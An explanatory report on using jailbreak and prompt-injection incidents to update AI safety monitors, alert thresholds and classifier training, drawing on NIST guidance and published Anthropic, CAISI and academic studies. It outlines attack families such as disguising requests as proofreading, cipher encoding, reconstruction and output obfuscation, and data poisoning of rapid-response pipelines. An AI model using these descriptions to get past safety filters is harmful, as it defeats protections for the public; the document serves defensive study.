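# Using past security incidents to update AI monitoring, alert thresholds and safety training

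## From an incident to a changed safeguard

Companies that run large AI models monitor how people and AI agents use them. Automated detectors, either fixed rules or trained classifiers, score how suspicious each request, response or action is, and the models themselves are trained to refuse some requests outright. Both safeguards sometimes fail. A security incident here is an attack or unauthorised action, by a person or an AI agent, that got past a safeguard or nearly did. Incident records are evidence of where the safeguards are weak. The developer can use them to change its picture of normal activity, the score at which a detector raises an alert, or the examples on which it trains its models and detectors. Computer security staff have long learned from incidents in this way. Their main difficulty, which AI developers share, is that the next attacker may do something slightly different.

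In a hypothetical case, a company offers a chatbot that it has trained to refuse help with making weapons. A reviewer sampling old conversations finds that the model gave such help because the user had presented the request as proofreading an old technical manual. This is a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse, and nobody at the company has seen this one before. The company's detector had given the conversation a score of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. No alert went out because the alert threshold, the score above which a detector blocks an action or notifies a person, was 0.80.

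### From the chat log to a cause

The company has now detected the jailbreak, though by luck and some weeks late. For the next steps, it can use the incident response guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), SP 800-61, which was revised for the third time in April 2025. That revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), is meant for organisations of any size or sector, so an AI developer has to adapt it. The first step is triage, in which staff verify that an incident really occurred, then estimate its severity and urgency. For the jailbreak, they check whether the model's answer was correct and usable or only sounded so, and whether the same wording works on other forbidden questions. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival, because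 resources are limited. A jailbreak that works across a whole forbidden subject deserves attention before one that worked once.

The company then has to find out how far the problem reaches. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can lead staff to underestimate an incident and let it continue elsewhere. Staff search the logs for differently worded versions of the same trick and find 40 conversations from 12 accounts, the oldest from three weeks ago. They keep these records unaltered because every later step depends on them.

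Finding the cause means reconstructing the sequence of events and then asking why each safeguard failed. The first explanation, such as "the detector had never seen this prompt", can be too shallow. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some attacks got past an earlier pair of jailbreak filters at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because one filter judged the model's replies without seeing the prompts that produced them. A lower threshold would have done little to stop those attacks. The researchers replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt, then paid outsiders to attack both versions, a practice known as red-teaming. The attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old filters and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, a little under half the rate.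 Because they found only two in the new version, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Staff next label each of the 40 conversations as an attack or as harmless. They should also collect and label harmless proofreading requests, because a detector will use any clue that separates its attack examples from its harmless ones. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin (2026) of the security company Zenity assembled 18 public datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts and found that a simple classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Several of those datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so recognising one of them reveals the label. If the company's new attack examples all involve proofreading and its harmless examples almost never do, its detector may learn to treat proofreading itself as a sign of an attack.

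The 2012 edition of the NIST guidance left lessons to a post-incident stage, which fed into preparation for the next incident. Nelson and colleagues replaced this cycle because, they argue, incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months. In their model, staff continuously collect lessons from every activity under a category named Improvement. They analyse and rank the lessons and pass them on to everyone concerned, often as soon as they identify them. These lessons can include attacker techniques that safeguards do not yet block and detectors do not yet flag. Staff still write an after-action report to close the incident. When users can copy a jailbreak from one another in an afternoon, sharing lessons early is probably more useful than the report.

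### Where the lesson can go

The company can apply what it has learned in three places. One is the baseline, the record of normal activity that a detector uses to identify unusual activity. If most of the 12 accounts sent the manual prompt over and over with small changes, which ordinary customers rarely do, a baseline of how often customers send near-identical prompts would make those accounts stand out, whatever the prompt's wording. The company also needs to remove the jailbreak conversations from the baseline. They passed as ordinary traffic for three weeks, and if they stay in the record, the detector will keep treating similar conversations as normal. Even a better baseline won't help catch an attacker who sends the prompt once, at midday, from an old account.

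Lowering the alert threshold helps when an attack scored just below it. A small reduction would have been enough to catch an attack that scored 0.78. The manual jailbreak scored 0.31, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag every harmless conversation that scores between 0.31 and 0.80. Fomin measured this trade-off on real detectors. Lowering one classifier's threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 raised the share of jailbreaks it caught from 59.5% to 71.2%, but it also raised the share of harmless prompts it flagged from 3.7% to 6.8%, and the classifier got no better at distinguishing the two. Developers commonly calibrate the threshold on ordinary conversations, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they allowed one of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats.

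When a score is as low as 0.31, the company has to change what the detector recognises, which takes new training examples. It can use the labelled conversations to retrain the detector. It can also use them as safety training data for the chatbot, meaning examples or tasks that teach a model to refuse, stop or stay within its permissions. Retraining is slower than changing an alert threshold, and its effects are less predictable. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, warns that it can be difficult or impossible to predict the impact of a change to a model without making the change and testing the result. Retraining also cannot fix a fault outside the model, such as a filter that reads only half of the conversation. A detector trained on 40 examples of one trick may learn to recognise only that trick.

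### What a lower threshold costs

Lowering the threshold takes minutes, so someone at the company will propose it on the first day. Three measures help to judge the proposal. Recall is the share of real attacks that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless activity that it flags. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks. Precision also depends on the base rate, meaning how common attacks are in the traffic, over which the detector has no influence:

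precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose the chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks.

| | Current threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 99% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Attacks flagged, out of 100 | 95 | 99 |
| Harmless requests flagged, out of 999,900 | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
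| Precision | about 9% | about 1% |

The lower threshold catches four more attacks a day but produces about 9,000 more false alerts. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert, daily review time grows from about 91 hours to about 840. Even the current threshold, despite its excellent-looking figures, produces ten false alerts for every true one. To reach 50% precision at the same recall, the detector would have to produce no more than 95 false alerts a day, a false positive rate of roughly 1 in 10,500.

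People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge such figures by intuition, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to computer security. He imagined a small office network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so 2 in 100,000 records come from attacks. A detector that catches all of these and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless records has a precision of only about two thirds. If it catches only 70% of them, precision falls to 58%. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision is about 2%. Axelsson believed that a person on duty would quickly learn to ignore such alarms. He had no experiment to support this, but it seems likely when 98 out of 100 alerts are wrong. He also pointed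 out that making an attack pattern more general to catch more variations raises the risk of false alarms. The company faces that tradeoff when it decides how broadly to describe the manual trick.

Precision can also change while the detector stays the same. If the jailbreak spreads and attacks rise from 100 to 1,000 a day, precision at the current threshold rises from 9% to about 49%. A benchmark in which attacks are common is misleading for the same reason. In the collection that Fomin used, 47% of the prompts are malicious, and the example detector's precision there would be above 99.8%.

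Anthropic's engineers found a way to ease the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a classifier that needs little computation screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a more accurate classifier that needs more. Only the second classifier can refuse a request, so a false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing time but customers don't notice it. An attack that the first classifier misses never reaches the second, so the engineers set the first classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal tests.

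### Testing the update

The company decides to clean its baseline, leave the threshold alone and retrain both the detector and the chatbot. The natural first check is a replay test, in which staff run the new detector over the records of the old incident to see whether it would have raised an alert. This is worth doing because an update that fails the test has missed its purpose, but a bad detector can also pass. A detector that only looks for exact copies of the 40 conversations would pass, even though it would be useless against a reworded attack. So would a detector that flags every request it receives, which would shut the service down.

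The detector that stores old conversations is an extreme case of overfitting to past attacks, or improving on attacks already seen without improving on new ones. To detect overfitting, staff have to compare the old and new detectors on material not used in the update. Mistakes in this kind of experiment are common. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists ten pitfalls that are frequent in security research, including in papers at leading conferences. Four tests cover most of what can go wrong, but each misses some problems.

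Staff can test a detector on traffic later than its training data, for example by training it on logs up to the end of May and scoring it on logs from June. Randomly splitting the May logs into training and test sets would be a weaker test, because copies of the same attack could end up in both sets. The June logs also show the effect of distribution shift, which occurs when traffic changes over time and no longer resembles the training data. However, nobody knows how many attacks June contained. Staff can count only the attacks that somebody found, so the measured recall will usually overstate the detector's true recall.

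In a held-out attack test, staff leave one kind of attack out of the update and use it only for testing. The company might withhold every role-play jailbreak in its archive. If the new detector catches all the manual prompts but no more role-play prompts than before, it has improved only on the kind of attack it was trained on. Fomin tested this systematically on detectors that use a language model's internal activations, training on all the datasets except one, testing on that one, and repeating the process for each dataset. He measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the detector's AUC was 0.996 when its training data included other prompts from the same datasets, and 0.912 when the dataset was new to it. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080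 to 0.165.

Results varied widely around the average. On one dataset accuracy hardly changed (97.9% against 96.7%), and on another it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. The detector built on Llama caught 98.9% of one set of attacks on AI agents, while the one built on a small Qwen model caught none. Of seven standard remedies for this kind of failure, the best improved average accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Anthropic also used held-out attacks. Sharma and colleagues (2025) included entirely novel jailbreaks in the test set for *Constitutional Classifiers*, and *Rapid Response* (2024) reports separate results for jailbreaks that resemble the observed ones and jailbreaks that do not. Fomin cautions that a good result on held-out data is not evidence of safety against an attacker who adapts to the detector.

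**An updated system also has to be tested with new attacks designed to break it.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, did this with a Claude model released in October 2024 that resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads and may obey against its user's wishes. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time on tasks not used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings. On a set of five malicious tasks, making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The model is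 now old, but the gap between 11% and 81% is a strong reason not to rely on replaying known attacks.

Later models are also vulnerable. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. A weakness of testing with fresh attacks is that the result depends on who attacks and for how long. Cunningham and colleagues ran a paid programme to attack their two-stage system, and no participant found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all the test questions. Experts outside the programme, using automated tools and much effort, did find universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the forbidden questions in a subject.

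Testing a detector on **harmless traffic** shows whether it flags too much. Sharma and colleagues ran their filters on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from Anthropic's own service and found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. A sample of that size is small for this purpose, because even a result with no false positives could not rule out a rate of 1 in 2,000, which would mean 500 false alerts a day in the company's traffic. The harmless text should also come from sources that are not in the detector's training data. On harmless emails from the failed energy company Enron, Fomin found a false positive rate of 0.8% when the training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it did not. For the company, a few thousand genuine proofreading requests would be an obvious addition to the test.

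The release of an update can also serve as a test. Anthropic ran its final system in shadow deployment, in which a new detector scores live traffic while the old safeguards still make the decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report that the system flagged 0.05% of this traffic. That rate would produce 500 alerts per million requests, including false alarms, compared with 3,800 at the earlier rate of 0.38%. NIST's draft profile recommends recording every change to the model, its training data and its settings when the company's own update goes live. If complaints about refused proofreading jobs then jump, the staff can see which change to reverse.

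## Retraining a jailbreak filter from a few observed attacks

The company in the example has 40 conversations that all rely on one trick, which is very little to train a detector on. Alwin Peng and four co-authors, several of them at Anthropic, published a method for this situation in *Rapid Response* (November 2024). They start with as little as one observed jailbreak, have a language model write many more in the same style, and use the results to update a filter. Anthropic later adopted the method for its own safeguards.

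The researchers doubted that anyone would soon build a defence that stops every jailbreak. Attackers had publicly broken one of the strongest defences of the time within hours of its release. In image recognition, a decade of work and thousands of papers had brought only limited progress against deliberately altered pictures. The researchers proposed accepting that some jailbreaks will succeed, watching for them, and blocking each new kind soon after it appears.

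Detection is therefore the critical step. The experiments assume that a developer who cannot recognise successful jailbreaks in real time can still find them later by reviewing the model's answers. The company in the example needed three weeks and some luck to do this.

### Writing a thousand attacks from one

The researchers call their central technique jailbreak proliferation. They give a language model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, one observed jailbreak and a different forbidden request. The model summarises how the jailbreak works, then writes a new prompt that applies the same approach to the new request. The researchers made 1,000 such attempts for each jailbreak strategy, spread over many forbidden requests. The manual jailbreak would give the company prompts that disguise all sorts of forbidden questions as proofreading jobs. Because these prompts share a disguise but cover different subjects,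 a filter trained on them learns to detect the disguise. This makes the genuine proofreading requests in its training data more important, since they train the filter not to block ordinary proofreading.

Some of the generated prompts fail to make a harmful request. In one published example, the model was supposed to write a jailbreak asking for bomb-making instructions but instead asked how to build a household warning signal for emergencies. The final training sets held about 1,000 prompts per strategy, so the researchers seem to have kept such failures in, labelled as attacks. A few probably do little damage, but if there were many, the filter could learn to block harmless requests that merely share a format with an attack.

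The researchers compared five ways of using the observed and generated prompts to protect a chatbot. In all five, a filter, Meta's Llama-Guard-2-8B, checks each prompt before the chatbot answers it. The table gives the results with one observed example of each attack strategy.

| Method | How it uses the examples | Attacks like those seen | Variants of those attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard Fine-tuning | Retrains the filter on the attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts | Success rate falls by a factor above 240 | Success rate falls by a factor above 15, the best result |
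| Regex | A language model writes text patterns, and the system blocks any prompt that matches one | Success rate falls by a factor above 15 | Clearly weaker than on familiar attacks |
| Embedding | Converts prompts into lists of numbers and trains a simple classifier on them | Smaller reduction | Clearly weaker than on familiar attacks |
| Guard Few-shot | Shows the filter the five most similar known attacks each time it judges a prompt | Smaller reduction | Holds up better than Regex and Embedding |
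| Defense Prompt | Adds a reminder of the chatbot's principles to the user's prompt | Smaller reduction | Sometimes better than on familiar attacks |

These figures are averages over three chatbots: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. To get training examples, the researchers ran each of six published jailbreak strategies on 100 forbidden requests. They used a different 100 requests to test familiar attacks and another 100 to test variants, so a filter could not score well by memorizing the requests' subjects. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful. The researchers also ran the update with 5 and with 25 examples per strategy, and most methods improved with more examples.

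The generated prompts account for much of the best method's success. Without them, attacks of both kinds together got past the retrained filter about 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% with 1,000 generated prompts per strategy. When the researchers used fewer generated prompts, they repeated them to keep the training set the same size, so the improvement came from variety, not volume. The quality of the model that writes the prompts mattered less. Replacing the weakest model they tried (8 billion parameters) with the strongest (405 billion) lowered the attack success rate by about 40%, though the trend was not perfectly steady. The full set of generated prompts roughly halved the rates for Regex and Embedding but barely changed the rate for Defense Prompt.

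### How far outside the variants were

The reduction by a factor of 240 means that about 4 in every 1,000 previously successful attacks would still succeed, compared with about 64 in 1,000 for the variants. The remaining risk is about 16 times as large on the variants, so the filter had partly learned features specific to the examples it saw. This overfitting was mild, because the filter still blocked most of the variants. Regex overfit more, as one would expect of a method that matches text.

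The second figure is less encouraging because the variants were fairly similar to the attacks in the training examples. One strategy encodes the forbidden request. The filter trained on examples in a Caesar cipher or numerical character codes, and the variant used Morse code. Another strategy hides the request in an unfinished table or computer program, and its variant used an unfinished paragraph. A third fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with forbidden requests, and its variant contained more examples. The filter can read only about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) and drops the middle of anything longer, so if both versions of this third attack exceeded that limit, it would have received much the same text.

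Every variant therefore belonged to a strategy represented in the filter's training data. The researchers did not run a held-out attack test of the kind described in the previous section, which would have meant training on five strategies and testing on the sixth. Their test attacks also came from fixed sets, so nobody revised prompts in response to the updated filter. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows how the response works might design attacks that evade it. The factor of 15 is best read as an estimate of protection against someone who alters a blocked jailbreak without learning how the new filter reacts.

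The researchers measured refusals of harmless prompts on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. All five methods raised the refusal rate by an amount the researchers considered acceptable, and retraining the filter raised it least. They set the retrained filter's threshold so that it refused as often on the training data as it had before retraining, so its gains come from better distinguishing attacks from harmless text.

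WildChat was an easy test, however. The harmless training prompts came from the same collection, and the researchers note that the original filter had probably never trained on it, so familiarity may explain part of the low refusal rate. Fomin's Enron emails showed how much familiarity can matter. The collection's compilers had also used moderation tools to remove inappropriate content, which probably took out some of the prompts a developer would most want to test, such as a nurse's question about poisoning.

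### Transfer to a different family of attack

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025), published a year later, did leave whole methods out of training. The researchers collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods and ran them on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict from the prompt alone whether the attempt would succeed. Half of the examples in each dataset were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

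When all the attack methods appeared in the training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three of the models and at least 70% of the time on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then withheld each of the ten most successful methods from training in turn. Accuracy on the withheld method was often below 50%, which is worse than chance, and the average was typically under 70%. Few probes exceeded 80%. Probes of every type did consistently better on a model from Mistral than on the others. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt, with no common feature for a detector to learn.

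I would be cautious about applying this directly to filters.

The probes had a harder task than a jailbreak filter because they had to separate successful attacks from failed ones, while a filter separates attacks from ordinary requests. Fomin's detectors did the easier task and lost less accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. Some of the probes also had few successful attacks to learn from. On the smallest Llama model, the median attack method worked 2% of the time, compared with 26% on the Mistral model. Kirch and colleagues point out that the Mistral model had no safety fine-tuning, but its larger number of successful attacks could also explain why the probes did better there.

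Anthropic is more optimistic about transfer. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), it expects its filters to become more robust as it fixes successive jailbreaks, because Sharma and colleagues found that training against one category of jailbreak could also help against entirely new ones. The two findings are compatible, since Anthropic's filters are full language models trained on far more varied data than a probe is. Even so, a developer that has retrained on six families of attack has little reason to assume protection against a seventh until it has tested one.

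### The method in Anthropic's deployed safeguards

Anthropic began using the method in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections for models that might help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) lists proliferation as one of the company's responses to a new jailbreak. The company aims to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks, depending on the threat. Its sources of new jailbreaks include its own monitoring, outside firms that watch public forums and black markets, and a bug bounty that pays people who report working attacks.

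Before the release, Anthropic tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked its earlier classifiers. It split the prompts by date, generated new ones from the first half and trained a classifier on the results. On the second half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic than the benchmark because people wrote the attacks and the test prompts came later than the training prompts. But the attackers had been working against the old classifiers, and many of the later prompts were presumably reworkings of earlier ideas. The test did not measure how those people would have responded when the new classifier blocked them.

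Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours. Deployment could add further delays, sometimes of days. The update also raised the false positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, or nearly four more harmless questions in every 100. Anthropic attributed this to heavier blocking of general biology and suggested adding harmless advanced biology to the training data.

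Whether a response within days is fast enough depends on what the attacker needs. Anthropic argues that an amateur trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that stops working after a few days is of limited use. It forecast, before it had any deployment record to go on, that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Anthropic also concedes that someone might quickly obtain a useful plan and carry it out without further help. *Rapid Response* contains the same reservation, since blocking the next attempt does not help if a single answer has already caused serious harm.

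Some attacks also exploit weaknesses that adding examples will not fix. Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds that got past Anthropic's earlier pair of classifiers. Reconstruction attacks scatter a forbidden request through harmless-looking text and have the model reassemble it. Output obfuscation attacks have the model disguise its reply, for instance by using innocent names for dangerous chemicals. The pair was vulnerable to both because neither classifier read the prompt and reply together, and the filter in the *Rapid Response* benchmark is not given the reply. Attackers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every test question despite the old pair, after 27 hours of work on average. They found one that worked against the single classifier that replaced the pair, after 100 hours.

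Such attacks make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The difference between the two suggests that a determined attacker could find a version that reduces accuracy less.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports results for the system that followed, which adds probes on the model's activations. The system adds about 1% to the computing power needed, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The gain in robustness is harder to judge than the reduction in computing power. At the rate attackers achieved against the old pair of classifiers,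 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, attackers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. Against the single classifier that replaced the pair, the expected number is about 1.8, so finding one is hardly evidence of further improvement.

More recent updates concern Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model with broader filters. SecurityWeek reports that before its launch, outside attackers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. Amazon later reported a narrower way past the model's cybersecurity filter. Anthropic responded by training an improved classifier to detect that behaviour, and requests it blocks go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the technique had exposed only routine defensive security work, which the filter blocks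 as a precaution. The company reports how often the new classifier blocks that specific technique, but that figure comes from a replay test and doesn't estimate how often the classifier would block a different technique.

Some reported jailbreaks are more urgent than others. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale that rates a cybersecurity jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest rating regardless of the other factors. Staff can raise a rating when no quick fix exists, which would apply to an attack that retraining cannot stop.

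Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would turn away many legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, describes how staff rewrote the rules that define permitted and forbidden content, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model fell by about 85%. Anthropic says the classifier still generally catches harmful and ambiguous research questions, but it gives no recall figure. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so professional biologists gained little from the update.

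### Attack examples as untrusted data

Unlike the August update, which started from rules written by Anthropic's staff, rapid response starts from text written by attackers, which the developer uses to generate more training prompts. In the benchmark, one observed jailbreak produced about 1,000 training prompts, roughly a sixth of all the attack examples for a typical chatbot, so a single bad example can strongly influence the new filter. A 2026 paper, *Rapid Poison*, found that attackers can feed poisoned examples into this kind of pipeline.

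A developer should therefore treat every observed attack as untrusted data. Staff first record where each observed jailbreak came from, when it arrived and who accepted it, and which jailbreak produced each generated prompt. If an example later turns out to be bad, they can remove it and everything derived from it, then retrain. They can also use the records to check whether one account or reporter has supplied a large share of the training data, and limit that share. Even a familiar source may submit bad examples, because bug bounties pay people for being good at attacking the system.

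A person should also read each observed jailbreak before it enters the pipeline. There are only a handful, so this takes minutes. Reading all the generated prompts is less practical, and a sample can miss rare bad ones. If 5 of 1,000 prompts are bad, a random sample of 100 will miss all five about 59% of the time. Sampling would reveal a model that often writes bad prompts, such as the household warning signal, but it is a poor way to find a few that somebody planted.

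For that reason the developer also has to test the new filter. Staff can run the old and new filters on the same harmless prompts and compare the results by subject and format, because an overall average can hide a sharp rise in false alarms in one group. Anthropic's biology questions are one group worth checking separately. Staff should also rerun archived attacks from earlier incidents, in case the new filter misses attacks that the old one caught. The test prompts should come from sources outside the incident feed, since a poisoned example that enters both the training data and the test could go unnoticed. If results for any group get markedly worse, staff keep the old filter running while they trace the cause, and temporarily block the specific attack if they cannot wait.

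## Keeping a jailbreak detector current through ten months of user traffic

Rapid response begins when somebody finds a new jailbreak. Until then, the detector scores traffic using what it learned from older attacks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how fast a jailbreak detector goes out of date and tried to keep one current without paying people to label every week's prompts.

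### Ten months of dated prompts

AI companies keep their users' conversations private, so the researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, built a substitute dataset from three public sources. It contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated February to December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak templates and voted on them. The researchers recovered 188 archived copies of the site, which gave them 76 usable templates. The site recorded votes but not how often people used each template, so the researchers simulated usage. They drew ten jailbreaks for each day, and each draw was equally likely to imitate a novice, who tends to pick a template with many votes, or an experienced user, who tends to pick one that is gaining votes quickly.

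Another 900 or so come from JailbreakHub, a collection of dated prompts from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing sites. Its labels were unreliable, as many of the 2,674 prompts marked as jailbreaks were long role-play stories written to get one piece of explicit text. The researchers removed 1,036 of these with keyword searches and checked the rest by hand. Most jailbreaks from both sources lacked a harmful request, so the researchers added a different one to each, which keeps a detector from scoring well by memorising requests.

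The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection that *Rapid Response* also used. To find jailbreaks in it, Piet and colleagues had a model answer every prompt and flagged harmful answers with OpenAI's moderation tool. They then read the 1,200 prompts that had produced the flagged answers and found 54 jailbreaks.

The benchmark is probably easier than real traffic. With 3,000 draws from 76 templates, each template appears about 40 times on average, so many of the attacks in a given week repeat a trick the detector has already seen. The draws also favour templates with many votes, which keeps old jailbreaks in circulation and slows month-to-month change. The researchers also left out harmless prompts from the role-play forums, which are among the prompts most easily mistaken for jailbreaks. Because the attacks and the harmless prompts come from different websites, a detector could partly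 be recognising the website, as Fomin's classifier did.

### Nine months without an update

The researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to classify prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, using human labels for the first month of data. They then left the detector unchanged for the other nine months. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, its false negative rate, the share of attacks it missed, rose from 0.2% at the start to 5.5% by the end.

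The scores of each day's lowest-scoring jailbreaks fell gradually over the months. A slightly altered attack would therefore usually still score high enough for the detector to label it correctly, and the researchers used this to update the detector.

The researchers update the detector by self-labelling. At the end of each week, the current detector labels every prompt that arrived that week. The researchers add these prompts to all the earlier data, treat the labels as correct and train a new version on the whole set. The new version scores the following week's traffic. No person labels anything after the first month. For comparison, the researchers ran the same weekly schedule with correct labels for every prompt, which would cost far too much in practice.

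| Detector | Attacks missed at a 1% false positive rate | Attacks missed at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged after the first month | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Self-labelling did as well as perfect labelling. The researchers repeated this comparison ten times. The figures are uncertain by about ±2 percentage points for the unchanged detector and by less than ±0.1 for the retrained ones, so the improvement at the stricter setting is fairly secure.

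### When the detector trains on its own mistakes

Self-labelling can reinforce a detector's mistakes. When a detector misses an attack, it labels the attack as harmless, and the next version trains on that label. If the company in the example had retrained weekly on its detector's own labels, the manual jailbreak would have entered the training data as harmless text, and the next version might have scored it even lower. Training on false alarms can reinforce them in the same way.

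Piet and colleagues found signs of this in one experiment where the detector started with correct labels for only the first week instead of the first month. They then varied how often it retrained.

| Retraining interval | Missed at 1% false positives, own labels | Missed at 0.3% false positives, own labels | Missed at 0.3% false positives, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
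| Monthly | 3.3% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Every two months | 3.7% | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| Never | 2.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

At the 1% setting, every self-labelled version did worse than the detector that never retrained. These are single runs, so a difference of half a percentage point could be chance, but the gap between self-labels and correct labels is too large and too regular to be chance. With a longer interval, the attacks have changed more by the time the detector labels them, so it gets more labels wrong.

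After a full month of correct labels, how often the detector was retrained hardly mattered. In the last month of the data, it missed 0.3% of attacks at a 0.1% false positive rate with either weekly or monthly retraining. A developer with a limited labelling budget would do well to spend it on the initial training set.

An attempt to save computing power also went badly. The researchers retrained only on the half of the prompts the detector was least certain about, reasoning that these would best show how attacks had changed. At a 1% false positive rate, the share of missed attacks rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, slightly above the 2.0% without retraining. Presumably, a detector also mislabels the prompts it is least certain about most often. Another version that used less computing power, training only a final layer on top of an otherwise fixed model, missed 3.6% of attacks without retraining, 4.4%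 with self-labels and 0.1% with correct labels.

Attacks are also far more common in the benchmark than in ordinary traffic. About one benchmark prompt in six is a jailbreak, so at 99.7% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, only about 1 in 200 of the detector's attack labels would be wrong. In the company's traffic, the same detector would produce about 100 correct attack labels and 1,000 wrong ones a day, and the next version would train on all of them. The company would need to have people check the attack labels first, or set a much stricter threshold for adding a prompt to the training data.

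Mistakes on a given kind of unfamiliar traffic also tend to be of one type, either false alarms or misses. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe the updates to a prompt filter sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. When they tested the March 2026 version on a new style of role-play jailbreak, it caught 97% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. On requests for help with gambling, which its training didn't cover, it caught only 43% of the harmful prompts. If Sangfor had trained the next version on the filter's own labels, that version would have learned that role-play is usually an attack and that help with gambling is mostly fine.

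### Trying a suspected jailbreak on other requests

Self-labelling cannot find an attack that looks nothing like the earlier ones. Piet and colleagues therefore built a separate method, active monitoring, that ignores a prompt's wording and tests what the prompt does. It relies on the fact that a universal jailbreak works with many different harmful requests. The method needs no labelled jailbreaks and has four steps:

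1. OpenAI's moderation tool checks the chatbot's answer, and only prompts that drew a harmful answer go further.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, separates the suspected trick from the harmful request. It gets this right about 95% of the time.
3. The system attaches the trick to ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small Mistral model that normally refuses all ten.
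4. The moderation tool checks the ten answers. If they contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak.

The last step counts kinds of harm because a long prompt can make the model ignore the request inserted into it. If the prompt is a violent story, the model might continue the story ten times, which gives ten harmful answers but only one kind of harm. A real universal jailbreak gives answers that match the inserted requests.

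At a 1% false positive rate, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer. It missed 18.5% of all attempts, because it discards unsuccessful ones at the first step. That is much worse than the self-labelled detector's miss rate, but active monitoring's performance did not decline over the ten months.

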